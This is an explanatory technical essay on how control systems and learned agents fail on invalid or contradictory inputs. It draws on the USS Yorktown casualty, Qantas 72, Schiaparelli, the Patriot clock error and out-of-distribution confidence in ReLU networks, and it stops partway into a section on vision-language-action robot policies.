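# How learned agents in control systems should fail when their inputs are invalid or contradictory

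## The USS Yorktown casualty and the terms needed to describe it

A control system is the set of sensors, computers and actuators (valves, motors, relays) that keeps a machine doing what its operators want. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and a ship's engine controls. The computers act on data that are sometimes bad, as when a sensor sticks, a file holds an impossible number, or two instruments disagree. Engineers have always had to decide what the system should do in these cases, but the decision is harder now that some control systems contain *learned agents*, components whose behaviour comes from training on data and whose outputs influence a machine.

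The American cruiser USS Yorktown is a well-known case of a bad input disabling a large machine. On 21 September 1997, during manoeuvres off Cape Charles, Virginia, a petty officer typed a zero into a database while calibrating a fuel valve. The ship's engineering computers crashed, and the ship lost propulsion for nearly three hours. The Navy called this an "engineering local area network casualty". In naval usage, a casualty is an equipment breakdown. The software was ordinary code written by programmers, and no learned agent was involved. But the case is useful here because the steps from the keystroke to the loss of propulsion are few enough to trace one by one, and people on several sides argued in print about which step was to blame.

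Most public information about the incident comes from the trade press. Slabodkin (1998), in *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water*, first reported it in Government Computer News (GCN), about ten months after it happened. The Navy's chief information officer then opened an inquiry. The Navy never released the resulting report, according to *When Smart Ships Divide by Zer0*, a 21st-anniversary essay on HackerNoon. The account below therefore relies on interviews, letters and one admiral's memorandum, and several of the people cited had a product or programme to defend.

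### The ship and its control loop

The Yorktown was the test bed for the Navy's Smart Ship programme, which aimed to run ships with fewer sailors by shifting some of their work to networked PCs. A year after the installation, GCN's *PCs let crew of USS Yorktown run a tight ship* (1997) described 30 machines running Microsoft's Windows NT operating system over a fibre-optic network. The machines ran the bridge and monitored damage control, engineering and maintenance. Slabodkin reported that the system reduced the crew by 10 percent and saved more than $2.8 million a year.

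The engineering part of this was the Standard Monitoring and Control System (SMCS), designed by the Canadian company CAE. It ran on 27 "miniature remote terminal units" and covered the propulsion, fuel, electrical and auxiliary systems.

Such a system works as a *control loop*. A sensor measures something, say the position of a valve. A controller compares the measurement with the position that the crew or another program has asked for, and sends a command to an actuator, which moves the valve. The sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats. The loop also depends on stored numbers, because a raw sensor signal means nothing until software converts it. A common conversion is

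position = (signal − signal when closed) ÷ (signal when open − signal when closed).

If a sensor gives 4 units when a valve is closed and 20 when it is open, a signal of 12 means that the valve is half open. Calculating this position involves dividing by the difference between 4 and 20, which are calibration values that somebody has to enter. If a wrong entry makes the two values equal, the divisor is zero and the position is undefined. Nobody has published the formula that the Yorktown's software used, so this example only illustrates how calibrating a valve can lead to a division by zero.

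Ben Tipps of Litton, the company that won the contract to equip the Yorktown's sister ships, explained that the Yorktown's motor-control system had once taken its instructions from the engine room but now took them from the automated system over the network (Rhea, 1998, *Smart ship*). Anything that stopped the network therefore also stopped the orders to the engines.

### From the valve to the engines

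The trouble started before the zero was entered, when a fuel valve was closed but SMCS did not show it as closed. SMCS normally displays a valve's state without any calibration. Cmdr. Eric Sweigard, the ship's commanding officer, gave this account in GCN's November 1998 article *Navy*, and said the petty officer then "started playing with the data". The July press reports did not mention the valve, which makes the petty officer look more careless than Sweigard's account does.

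The petty officer entered the zero in the Remote Data Base Manager, one of the SMCS programs. Vice Adm. Henry Giffin, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's surface ships, described what happened next in a memorandum of 24 October 1997, which Slabodkin summarised. The computers could not divide by zero, the database overflowed, and the overflow crashed every console on the network and every remote terminal unit. The ship then lost control of its propulsion.

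It is unclear how a division by zero becomes an overflow. Navy officials spoke at different times of a database overload, a database overflow and a buffer overflow. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold, and dividing by zero does not ordinarily cause one. McCarthy, writing on the Politech mailing list, had the same difficulty with *Scientific American*'s account, in which data leaked out of temporary storage.

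The recovery is better documented. In GCN's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash*, CAE's marketing manager, Roger Baker, recalled that the company's staff responded to a request for help within two hours and supplied a workaround that let the crew reboot the whole control system. Petty Officer Phillip Cramer told GCN that the crew had since learned to bring everything back up by changing the zero to any other number. If the machines had only crashed, restarting them should have been enough. The need to change a stored value suggests that the zero stayed in the database and that each machine read it again on starting. This is an inference, but it fits the facts better than any mechanism the Navy described.

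### Invalid inputs, contradictory inputs, and three words for what goes wrong

An *invalid input* is a value that is malformed, missing, stale or outside the range that the receiving component was built for. Malformed inputs include letters where a number belongs and a message that breaks off halfway. A stale value was correct earlier but may no longer be, such as a valve position from ten minutes ago. The Yorktown's zero was well formed, present and fresh, but it was out of range, perhaps only for the program that divided by it. Gil Young, a network engineer whom GCN quoted, argued that anyone should be able to type a zero without causing a crash, especially if the zero stands for a closed valve. A number can make sense to the person who enters it and still be invalid for the component that receives it, so nobody can judge validity from the value alone.

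*Contradictory inputs* are two or more inputs, each acceptable alone, that cannot all be true or cannot all be obeyed. The Yorktown had contradictory inputs before it had an invalid one: a valve was closed, but a screen showed it as not closed. The petty officer tried to resolve the contradiction by editing a stored value, which created the invalid input.

Engineers who work on dependable systems also separate three words that everyday speech runs together. A *fault* is a cause. An *error* is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A *failure* is wrong service that others can observe. A fault can sit in a program for years without causing an error, as a missing check does until someone enters the value it should have caught. And when one component fails, its failure is a fault from the point of view of the next component along, which is how a small thing travels. Applied to the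 Yorktown, with some guesswork in the middle rows, the words sort the events like this:

| Part of the ship | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve display | Unknown, perhaps a bad calibration value | SMCS holds the wrong position for the valve | The screen does not show the valve as closed |
| Database program | No check on the field, then a zero in it | An undefined division and some kind of overflow | The program stops giving correct service |
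| Consoles and terminal units | Dependence on the database program | Unknown | All of them crash |
| Propulsion | No orders over the network | No valid command in the engine controls | The ship stops |

### Where the accounts conflict

The most prominent dispute was over whether the Yorktown had been towed. Slabodkin, citing Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer at the Atlantic Fleet Technical Support Center, reported that the ship had needed a tow into Norfolk and two days of repairs at the pier. Fleet officials denied the tow and said the stoppage lasted two hours and 45 minutes. DiGiorgio then denied in GCN's *Letters to the Editor* (1998) that he had said the ship was towed into Norfolk, but the editor stood by the story.

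Sweigard said the ship reached Norfolk under its own power. Capt. Richard Rushton, an earlier commanding officer, said in GCN's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* that it came back on emergency power and had never needed a tow. Because the supposed witness also disowned the story, the September tow probably did not happen. Accounts of tows after other failures conflict. DiGiorgio wrote of them and Ron Redman of the Aegis programme office spoke of several, but Rushton denied them all. The two days at the pier are compatible with a stoppage of under three hours at sea.

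The accounts also disagree on smaller details. According to Sweigard, the crew restored the network in about two hours while the ship was already making its way to port, which is hard to reconcile with the ship being dead in the water for two hours and 45 minutes. Stutz (1998), in *Sunk by Windows NT*, counted 16 computers on the network, while others counted 27 or 30. Later retellings diverge further. Maritime Reporter (2017) says that all the other computers on the ship crashed, whereas Giffin's memorandum refers to the consoles and terminal units of one network.

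The dispute over blame matters more, because each answer implies a different repair. DiGiorgio blamed Windows NT. His article "The Smart Ship Is Not the Answer", published in the June 1998 issue of the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, compared putting NT on a warship to trusting in luck. Redman told Slabodkin that NT had caused shutdowns aboard the Yorktown and that Unix, an older family of operating systems, was better suited to controlling machinery. Microsoft, CAE and Rushton, each with a stake in the answer, disputed this. Ron Turner, who ran the Navy's inquiry, told GCN while it was still going on that the cause looked like "a basic programming problem". By November the Navy had attributed the failure to human error.

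Some of the best analysis of the failure came from readers' letters to GCN. Brian Markey, the head of a software company, explained in GCN's *Letters to the Editor* (1998) that NT responds to a division by zero by raising an *exception*, a signal that the application is supposed to handle. If it doesn't, NT shuts the application down to protect everything else, much as Unix would. This explains why one program stopped, but not why 27 terminals went down. A correspondent from the Air Force made this point in GCN's *Letters to the Editor* (1999), writing that operating systems had protected themselves from faulty applications since the early 1970s, so runaway valve software did not sufficiently explain the loss of a whole network.

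Something else must have caused the machines to fail together. Either NT let a failing application crash the whole computer, or every terminal depended on the same database and failed on the same zero. Cramer's fix makes the shared database more likely, since changing a number in a field does not repair an operating system. It does not rule out NT, because nobody has said publicly whether the 27 computers themselves crashed or only the SMCS software on them.

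"Human error" is the weakest of the three explanations. The petty officer entered the zero, but Rushton acknowledged to GCN that the Navy had intentionally left out the data-field safeguards that production systems use to catch such mistakes. He described this as a risk he and his colleagues had weighed and accepted. Thomas Temin, GCN's editor, blamed bad software design in *It's a smart lesson* (1998), and that seems right.

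CAE's position supports the editor's reading, though the company had a product to defend. Its engineer David Schreder told GCN that the Yorktown's version of SMCS was obsolete by CAE's standards and those of foreign navies. Company officials said newer versions would have prevented the overload when someone entered a zero. CAE had fitted the system in eight months, while such projects usually took about three years. Baker said the ship had gone to sea without the formal testing and software certification that CAE's products normally go through, and with a maintenance terminal that let the crew make adjustments a finished system would not have allowed. CAE's claim covers only a zero in a data field, so it doesn't show that the newer version would have survived other bad values.

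### DiGiorgio's criticism and the Navy's answer

In his most quoted argument, DiGiorgio wrote that a $2.95 pocket calculator gives you a zero when you divide by zero and continues to the next instruction, so a warship's computers should be able to do the same. Markey's company tried dividing by zero on three calculators. One displayed "-E-" and the other two displayed "Err".

The correction matters because a calculator that returned zero would give its user a wrong number that looked right. If a control program did the same with a valve position, the loop would keep running and act on the wrong value. Real calculators return no number and stay ready for the next calculation, which is much better than what DiGiorgio's imaginary calculator or the Yorktown's system did.

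His other argument has held up better, and it applies whichever operating system the ship ran. He told Slabodkin, "There is very little segregation of error when software shares bad data." The Yorktown's computers had gone down one after another, and he expected the same domino effect on other shipboard networks. He also asked what would have happened in combat.

The Navy responded with training. Officials said that administrators now knew about the zero and had learned to bypass a bad data field and change the value. Sweigard added that ships do sometimes go dead in the water and that his crew could now react. A reader of the RISKS Digest (1998), an online forum on computer hazards, called this a "RISK-prone way of handling the problem". The criticism is reasonable because the training deals with one known value and applies after the engines have stopped.

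Sweigard also mentioned changes to prevent a recurrence, without saying what they were. Redman promised that future Smart Ships would have redundant systems. The programme eventually shrank for reasons that went well beyond the zero entry. *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'* (Walsh, 2001) reported that Litton's first installation took 70 weeks instead of the planned nine, and that the Navy then chose to keep the old copper data cable in place of at least one of the new fibre-optic networks.

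### Five places where the chain could have broken

The easiest place to stop the failure was at data entry, with an *entry check*. A line of code that rejected a zero in that field would have given the petty officer an error message, though the valve would still have read wrongly. An entry check only works if someone thinks of the bad value in advance.

The next term, *crashing program*, refers to the database program. Even with the zero stored, it could have handled the exception as Markey described, by reporting the bad field and perhaps continuing with the last good value. In its own defence, Microsoft similarly told GCN that programmers should have kept the application from propagating errors.

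The network also let the failure of one program disable 27 terminals, which was avoidable. The usual remedy is partitioning, which means dividing a system so that an error in one part cannot reach the others. DiGiorgio was asking for this under another name.

The ship's *fallback* was limited. Slabodkin reported that the Yorktown had no backup systems. Rushton pointed to two emergency power units, which could move the ship but did not back up its computers. A second set of computers might not have helped much. If it had run the same program on the same database, it would have processed the same zero and crashed for the same reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Designers also have to decide what a fallback should do. It can stop the system in a safe condition (fail-safe), though stopping is hardly safe for a warship in combat. It can instead keep the function going (fail-operational),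 or at least send out nothing wrong (fail-silent).

The last term is *recovery*, which knowing the cause seems to have shortened by about two hours. Rushton told GCN that the ship had lost propulsion to buffer overflows twice before, during his command, and that the crew had known the cause and restored the systems quickly. Rhea said that each of two losses, presumably the same two, lasted about 30 minutes. In September 1997 the crew needed help from the manufacturer and close to three hours. The earlier losses also gave the Navy fair warning, and Rushton said that he and his programmers had known such an event was possible.

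### Learned agents, and how far the case applies to them

The three main kinds of learned agent sit at different places in the control loop. A *neural-network controller* takes the controller's place. It receives measurements as a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a command such as a fuel flow, often many times a second. A *perception model* turns camera images, radar or sonar into a description of the surroundings ("small boat, 400 metres ahead") for other software to act on. A *language-model agent* reads text such as logs, manuals and requests from the crew, and acts by calling tools, for example to query a database, change a setting or fill in a field. It is slower than the other two and works roughly where a human operator would.

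The lessons from the Yorktown that apply most safely to learned agents concern the system around the component that failed. A shared database spreads a bad value whether the programs reading it are hand-written or neural networks. A dead network cannot deliver orders, whatever computed them. These problems, like the missing backup and a crew that does not know which field to change, depend on how the parts of the system connect, so replacing one part with a learned agent does not remove them.

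A zero in the input would not normally stop a neural network the way an unhandled division by zero visibly stops a conventional program. A layer of the network typically computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W and b hold the learned weights, and f is a simple fixed function. A zero in x just removes one term from each sum, so the network still outputs a command that looks like any other. That command may be good or terrible, and nothing in the calculation indicates which. This is uncomfortably close to how DiGiorgio's imaginary calculator behaves. The Yorktown is therefore a poor guide to how a learned agent will fail, and it probably makes such agents look safer than they are, because the ship's crew at least knew at once that they had a problem.

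The repair also does not transfer fully to a learned agent. A programmer can read the code, see that a certain field is a divisor, and forbid zero. A large network has no comparable line of code that shows which inputs it handles well. Those inputs depend on the training data, and they may exclude unusual combinations of individually ordinary values. A range check in front of a learned agent is still worth having, but it covers a smaller share of the dangerous inputs than it would for the Yorktown's database program.

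A language-model agent's role would be closest to the petty officer's. Suppose an agent has write access to a calibration database and is told to fix a mismatch between a valve and its display. An obvious approach is to edit the stored value until the display agrees. The agent might know enough to avoid entering a zero, or it might stop and ask, but only experiments with such agents can show how often it would do either. If it did enter a zero, the later failures on the Yorktown would have followed just as they did in 1997, because none of them depended on who entered the value.

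## Checking inputs before they reach the agent

The entry check that the Yorktown lacked is one example of an input check. Engineers put these checks between the source of a value (a sensor, a database or an operator) and the component that acts on it, whether ordinary code or a learned agent. Five kinds of input check are common.

### Five checks and their gaps

A *format check* catches malformed values but lets through any well-formed one, including a correct number under the wrong label. This probably happened on 7 October 2008 aboard Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air-data units was probably labelling values of one quantity as another. The unit sent these values on as valid data, and some of them reached the flight computers as angles of attack (the angle between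 the wing and the oncoming air).

A *range check* compares a value with a lower and an upper limit. It catches impossible readings but lets through wrong ones that are possible. If it runs after readings are averaged, it can miss impossible ones too. The A330's computers had limits of −10° and +30° for the angle of attack, but applied them to the average of two sensors. The faulty unit was sending 50.6° and the other a correct 2.3°, so the average, as the ATSB reconstructed it, was about 26°, which is within the limits.

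A *rate-of-change check* compares each value with the previous one and rejects any change larger than the machine could have made in that time. Such a check might have helped the European test lander Schiaparelli, which crashed on Mars in October 2016 after its computed altitude went from several kilometres to below ground level almost at once. In *ExoMars 2016*, the public version of the official inquiry, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) recommended a check for that jump. A rate-of-change check misses slow drift, because each step is small. It also needs a correct starting value, because if the first reading is wrong, the check can reject the correct one that follows.

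An *age check* subtracts a value's timestamp from the current time and rejects the value if it is too old. This catches a dead link or a frozen program. It misses an old value with a new timestamp, which can happen when a relay re-timestamps each message before forwarding it. The check also depends on correct clock arithmetic.

The most powerful of the five is *consistency with a physical model*. Software predicts what the sensor should read, using physics and other measurements, and refuses the reading if the difference is too large. This can catch a value that looks perfectly normal on its own, such as a valve that reads open while no fuel flows. Some of these checks are very cheap. Tolker-Nielsen's list includes the rules that altitude cannot be negative and that a descending lander cannot accelerate downwards faster than gravity. The weakness is that a mismatch doesn't reveal which side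 is wrong. If the prediction is bad, the system throws out a good measurement. (Comparing several sensors of the same quantity with one another is a different technique, with problems of its own.)

### NaN, the value that slips past a limit

Computers usually handle fractions in *floating-point* arithmetic, which includes a value called NaN, for "not a number". NaN lets a calculation with no answer return something instead of stopping the program. Zero divided by zero gives NaN, and so does infinity minus infinity. A nonzero number divided by zero gives infinity, which can turn into NaN in a later step.

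According to the coding rules of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the comparisons <, ≤, >, ≥ and = are all false when either side is NaN. If a valve position x must lie between 0 and 100, a check that rejects x when it is less than 0 or greater than 100 will therefore let NaN through. The programmer can fix this by accepting x only if it is at least 0 and at most 100, because NaN fails both comparisons.

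| Test | x = 50 | x = 150 | x = NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if x < 0 or x > 100 | Lets it through | Rejects it | Lets it through |
| Accept only if x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 100 | Lets it through | Rejects it | Rejects it |

The two tests give the same result for every ordinary number, so the difference is easy to miss until an input is NaN. An explicit test for NaN and infinity before any comparison is even safer, because it doesn't depend on how the programmer wrote the limits.

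Once inside, NaN spreads. Any sum or product that includes it is NaN as well, and SEI notes that the trouble may surface in a distant part of the code. Consider a smoothing filter that computes

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × new reading.

A single NaN reading makes a running average NaN, and it stays NaN whatever the later readings are, because each new average is computed from the previous one.

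NaN can also arrive in external data. Standard C functions that convert text to numbers accept "NAN", so a format check built on them lets it through. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that some Python datasets use NaN on purpose to mark missing data.

In October 2020, a driverless race car crashed into a concrete wall during a public demonstration. The account in *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) relies on a single witness, one of the team's engineers, who explained the crash in online comments. During a preparatory lap with a human at the wheel, the steering signal became NaN and stayed that way. The team's validation covered only valid numbers. The NaN appeared on the telemetry monitors among about 1,500 other values, but the operators were watching the failure indicators, which were all green. When the car received permission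 to drive itself, it accelerated normally with its wheels locked to the right and hit the wall. Something between the steering signal and the steering motor must have converted NaN into "full right", though the engineer didn't say what.

A neural network can make a similar conversion. In a fully connected layer, which computes f(Wx + b), a single NaN in x makes every sum NaN, even where the weight is zero, because zero times NaN is still NaN. If f passes NaN along, the network's output is NaN and a check on the output can catch it. But a common choice for f is the larger of zero and the sum, and some implementations return zero when the sum is NaN. Every unit in the layer then gives zero, and the network produces an ordinary command that no longer depends on any of its inputs. A check on the output would not catch this, so the test for NaN belongs in front of the network.

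### Four responses to a failed check

Suppose a controller with a single angle-of-attack sensor receives the A330's false reading of 50.6°, and a range check with limits of −10° and +30° catches it. Rejecting the value leaves the controller without an angle. *Clamping*, or moving the value to the nearest limit, gives 30°. Holding the last good value gives 2.3°, and substituting an estimate gives whatever a model of the aircraft predicts. Clamping would be the worst choice, because an angle of 26° was enough to make the A330 pitch down.

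Rejecting an input adds nothing false to the control loop, but most controllers need a value on every cycle, so other code has to supply one. Rejection works best when there is a spare source. The A330's computers compared angle-of-attack values from three air-data units. If one unit's value differed too much from the median for more than one second, the computers discarded that unit for the rest of the flight and used the other two. The false spikes on flight 72 were too short to trigger this rule.

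Clamping an invalid reading hides the fault. A reading of 50.6° is obviously wrong, but once clamped to 30° it could be true, and every later range check will pass it. The Schiaparelli lander shows how serious the effect can be. When its parachute opened, the lander swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its scale. The sensor raised a flag, and while the flag was up the software assumed a constant rotation at the maximum rate, although the lander was actually swinging back and forth. The software calculated orientation by *integration* (adding up rotation rate × time), so the false rate accumulated into an error of about 165°, and the software estimated that the lander was almost upside down.

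The radar altimeter was working, but it measured distance along its beam, and the software converted that distance to height:

altitude = distance × cos(angle from vertical).

The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would give an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres. The computer released the parachute, then cut the thrusters after three seconds because the rule for switching them off used the lander's total energy, which the large negative altitude made negative. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters should have burned for 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

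The clamp's duration mattered more than the clamp itself. The project team believed that the sensor's flag would stay on for 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured this when the hardware arrived. Tolker-Nielsen judged that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had stayed on for only that long.

Holding the last good value is harmless for a moment, but it soon becomes misleading because the machine appears to have stopped changing. The designer must also decide how to end the hold, which the A330's design handled badly. When one angle-of-attack reading deviated from the others, the computers held the previous value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average for a single sample, without limiting its rate of change or comparing the three sensors. The spike had nearly always gone by then, but on flight 72 a second spike was present at that instant, and the computers accepted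 26° as the true angle.

After that sample, the normal rate limit applied again. It was meant to block sudden false values, but a false value had already got in, so the limit slowed the return to the true one. The elevators moved 10° nose-down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Still, the ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, so the hold was well designed except for how it ended. A value that comes back after a hold needs at least the same checks as any other value.

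The last option, substituting an estimate, gives the smoothest result but can stay wrong the longest. The Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander this way on 26 April 2023. *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (ispace, 2023) describes how the lander passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres and the measured altitude rose just as sharply. The software attributed the gap between the measurement and its own estimate to a broken sensor, and ignored the sensor from then on. Without the sensor to correct it, the estimate reached zero while the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then presumably fell.

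ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the company had chosen the filter to make the lander more robust against sensor failure. The company had also changed the landing site after its critical design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

Schiaparelli's designers made the opposite choice. Its software also found that the radar disagreed with the estimate, but after five seconds it used the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing without it was impossible. The software then combined the correct radar distance with the wrong orientation. In both landers the altimeter was right and the estimate was wrong, and neither program had a procedure for that case.

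All four responses raise a further problem for a learned agent, which cannot tell a measured 30° from a clamped one. The designer can add a second input for each sensor, set to 1 for a real measurement and 0 for a replacement, but this helps only if the training data included plenty of replacements. For a language-model agent, the designer can put a few words of warning beside the number. A warning isn't enough by itself, though. On Schiaparelli, the rotation sensor raised its flag, but the software responded to it badly.

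### Dhahran, 1991: a wrong value that looked right

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery assigned to protect the air base there did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

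After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed only the radar returns from a small region around that point, and this region was called the *range gate*. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

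Binary notation cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third. It runs 0.000110011001100… without end, and the Patriot's 24-bit registers had to cut it off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, an article of July 1992, worked out that the computer kept 23 digits after the point. The part it dropped is worth 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.0000000954 seconds for each tick of the clock. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, and

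3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO gives the same error and the distance by which it moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The battery had been running for over 100 hours. According to Army officials, the system lost a target once the gate had shifted by half its size, which GAO said took about 20 hours of running. The distances in GAO's table imply a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second, but its text says a Scud flies at 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At that speed, the last shift in the table would be roughly 575 metres. GAO doesn't explain the difference, but at either speed the Scud would have been far outside the gate.

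Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time *between* two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by the same factor, their difference is wrong by only one part in a million. The answer turned out to lie in a repair. Programmers had added a more accurate conversion when they adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. Write t₁ and t₂ for the true times of the two pulses, and suppose that the old conversion handled the first and the new one the second. The computed interval is then

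t₂ − t₁(1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + 2⁻²⁰ t₁.

The last term grows as the system runs, reaching 0.343 seconds at 100 hours, the figure in GAO's table. The conversion error would have done no harm if both conversions had been equally inaccurate.

None of the five checks would have flagged this error if applied to the clock. The time was a well-formed number in a sensible range, it rose steadily, it was fresh, and it agreed with a good clock to one part in a million. A test could have converted the same tick count by both routes and compared the results, but few people would write one unless they already suspected the conversion. The range gate was itself a model-consistency check on the radar returns, and it excluded a correct measurement because the prediction was wrong, as ispace's filter did 32 years later.

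*Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) identifies two design flaws. The system represented a number poorly, and it used the time since start-up when the time since a recent event would have been sufficient. Correcting either flaw would have been enough to prevent the failure. The second is more relevant to input checking, because an input that grows without limit will eventually go beyond the conditions its designers tested.

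On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so even an accurate clock might not have saved the barracks.

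### Strict or generous

Programmers have argued for decades about how strict a receiver should be about its inputs. The *robustness principle* of the early internet favors leniency: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) explains why the principle made sense and argues that people have applied it too widely.

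The best case for tolerating deviations from a specification starts with the fact that no specification is perfect. Two competent teams can read the same document differently, so a receiver that refuses every deviation will refuse some messages that are harmless or even correct. An imperfect system that works is also worth more than a perfect specification that nobody has built. And strictness can do far more harm than the error itself. BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes across the internet, originally required a router to reset its whole connection with a neighbour after one invalid update, even though the neighbour might only have copied the bad value from another router. Many operators ignored the rule and dropped just the affected route, and a later standard made that the official behaviour.

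The best argument for strictness is that a tolerated error never gets fixed, because nobody notices it. Over the years, other programs come to depend on it, and new ones have to imitate it. Thomson and Schinazi give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some servers wrongly broke off a connection if the opening message ended with an empty field. Client developers worked around this by putting a nonempty field last, and the bug became an unwritten part of the protocol. If it had caused a fatal error in the first test, a programmer would have fixed it.

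That argument applies only when somebody can fix the sender, and Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that people can update in good time. Nobody can repair a sensor on a spacecraft that is descending to Mars. In a control system, refusing an input may also mean losing the function that depends on it, which is much worse than dropping a connection. It therefore seems right to be strict on the test bench, where a crash wastes an afternoon, and to follow the later BGP rule in operation: refuse the smallest possible piece, decide beforehand what replaces it, and report every refusal to someone who can act on it. On the Yorktown, refusing only the bad field would have left the engineers with a problem they could manage.

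The case for strict input checks is stronger for learned agents, because the way they work makes them tolerant of faulty input. Thomson and Schinazi mention a reading of the robustness principle under which a receiver processes a faulty message according to what the sender probably meant. A language-model agent does this all the time. If a crew member asks it to set a valve to "1O percent", with a letter O in place of the zero, it will very likely set the valve to 10 and be right. If a log entry breaks off after "set the valve to 1", it may fill in the rest just as readily, and unless a stricter program has checked the text first, there will be no record that anything was missing.

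## What learned components do with unfamiliar inputs

Input checks catch the bad values that developers anticipated. Nobody can list everything missing from a learned agent's training data, so some *out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning inputs unlike that data, will still reach the agent. Most learned components turn such an input into an output of the usual form, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

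### An output for every input

A conventional program can crash on an operation with no defined result, as the Yorktown's did when it divided by zero. A trained network's layers contain hardly any such operations, so they produce an output for any finite input.

The last layer then usually forces the result into a familiar shape. A network that steers a ship might end in a function that squeezes any number into the range from −35° to +35°, the limits of the rudder. A range check on the output is then useless, because every possible output passes it. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, usually ends in the *softmax* function. Softmax turns a score s for each class into a share of 100 percent:

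confidence in class k = exp(s for class k) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all classes.

An image classifier gives each class a share, and the shares add up to 100 percent even when the picture shows none of the classes. A language model likewise gives a share to every word fragment in its vocabulary, so there is always a next word.

Training constrains a network's behaviour only near the training examples. Suppose that all the training inputs lie between 0 and 10 and that the right output equals the input. A network that computes y = x fits these examples perfectly, and so does one that computes y = x + 2 × max(0, x − 10), because the extra term is zero for every input up to 10. Tests on inputs in the same range cannot distinguish the two networks, but at x = 30 the first outputs 30 and the second outputs 70.

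### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for a large family of classifiers, confidence rises rather than falls on unfamiliar inputs. The theorem covers networks built from *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

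The input space of such a network divides into regions within which no unit switches between zero and a positive value, so every class score is a linear function of the input in each region. A network with finitely many units has finitely many regions, and each is convex. Multiplying an input by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each class score has the form a + αv, where a and v are constants for that class. The lead of the class with the largest v grows with α, so the confidence that softmax assigns to that class approaches 100 percent.

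Suppose a network decides whether a radar echo of strength x comes from a boat or a buoy. All the training echoes had strengths between 0 and 3. The score for "boat" is max(0, x − 1) and the score for "buoy" is always 1.

| Echo strength | Score for "boat" | Score for "buoy" | Confidence in "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 98.2% |
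| 12 | 11 | 1 | 99.995% |
| 30 | 29 | 1 | over 99.9999999% |

An echo of strength 30 may well come from something other than a boat or a buoy, such as another ship's radar transmitting straight into the antenna. Yet the network labels it "boat" with far higher confidence than it gave any real boat in training.

A designer therefore cannot catch these inputs by demanding a minimum confidence, and Hein and colleagues note that rescaling the scores before softmax does not help either. A *radial basis function* network avoids the problem because each score is a sum of terms, each centred on a training example and shrinking with distance from it. Far from the data every score is close to zero, so with two classes the confidence is near 50 percent. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on noise images, which lowered their confidence on images from unrelated datasets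 too.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel brightness is bounded, and a range check in front of the radar classifier would have stopped the echo of 30. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that rescale their internal values at every layer, as most language models do. And an input can be strange without being large, which is the more common problem in the experiments that follow.

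### Robots with faulty cameras

Much of the recent evidence on control comes from *vision-language-action* (VLA) policies. These networks combine a perception model and a controller. They take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements of a robot arm.

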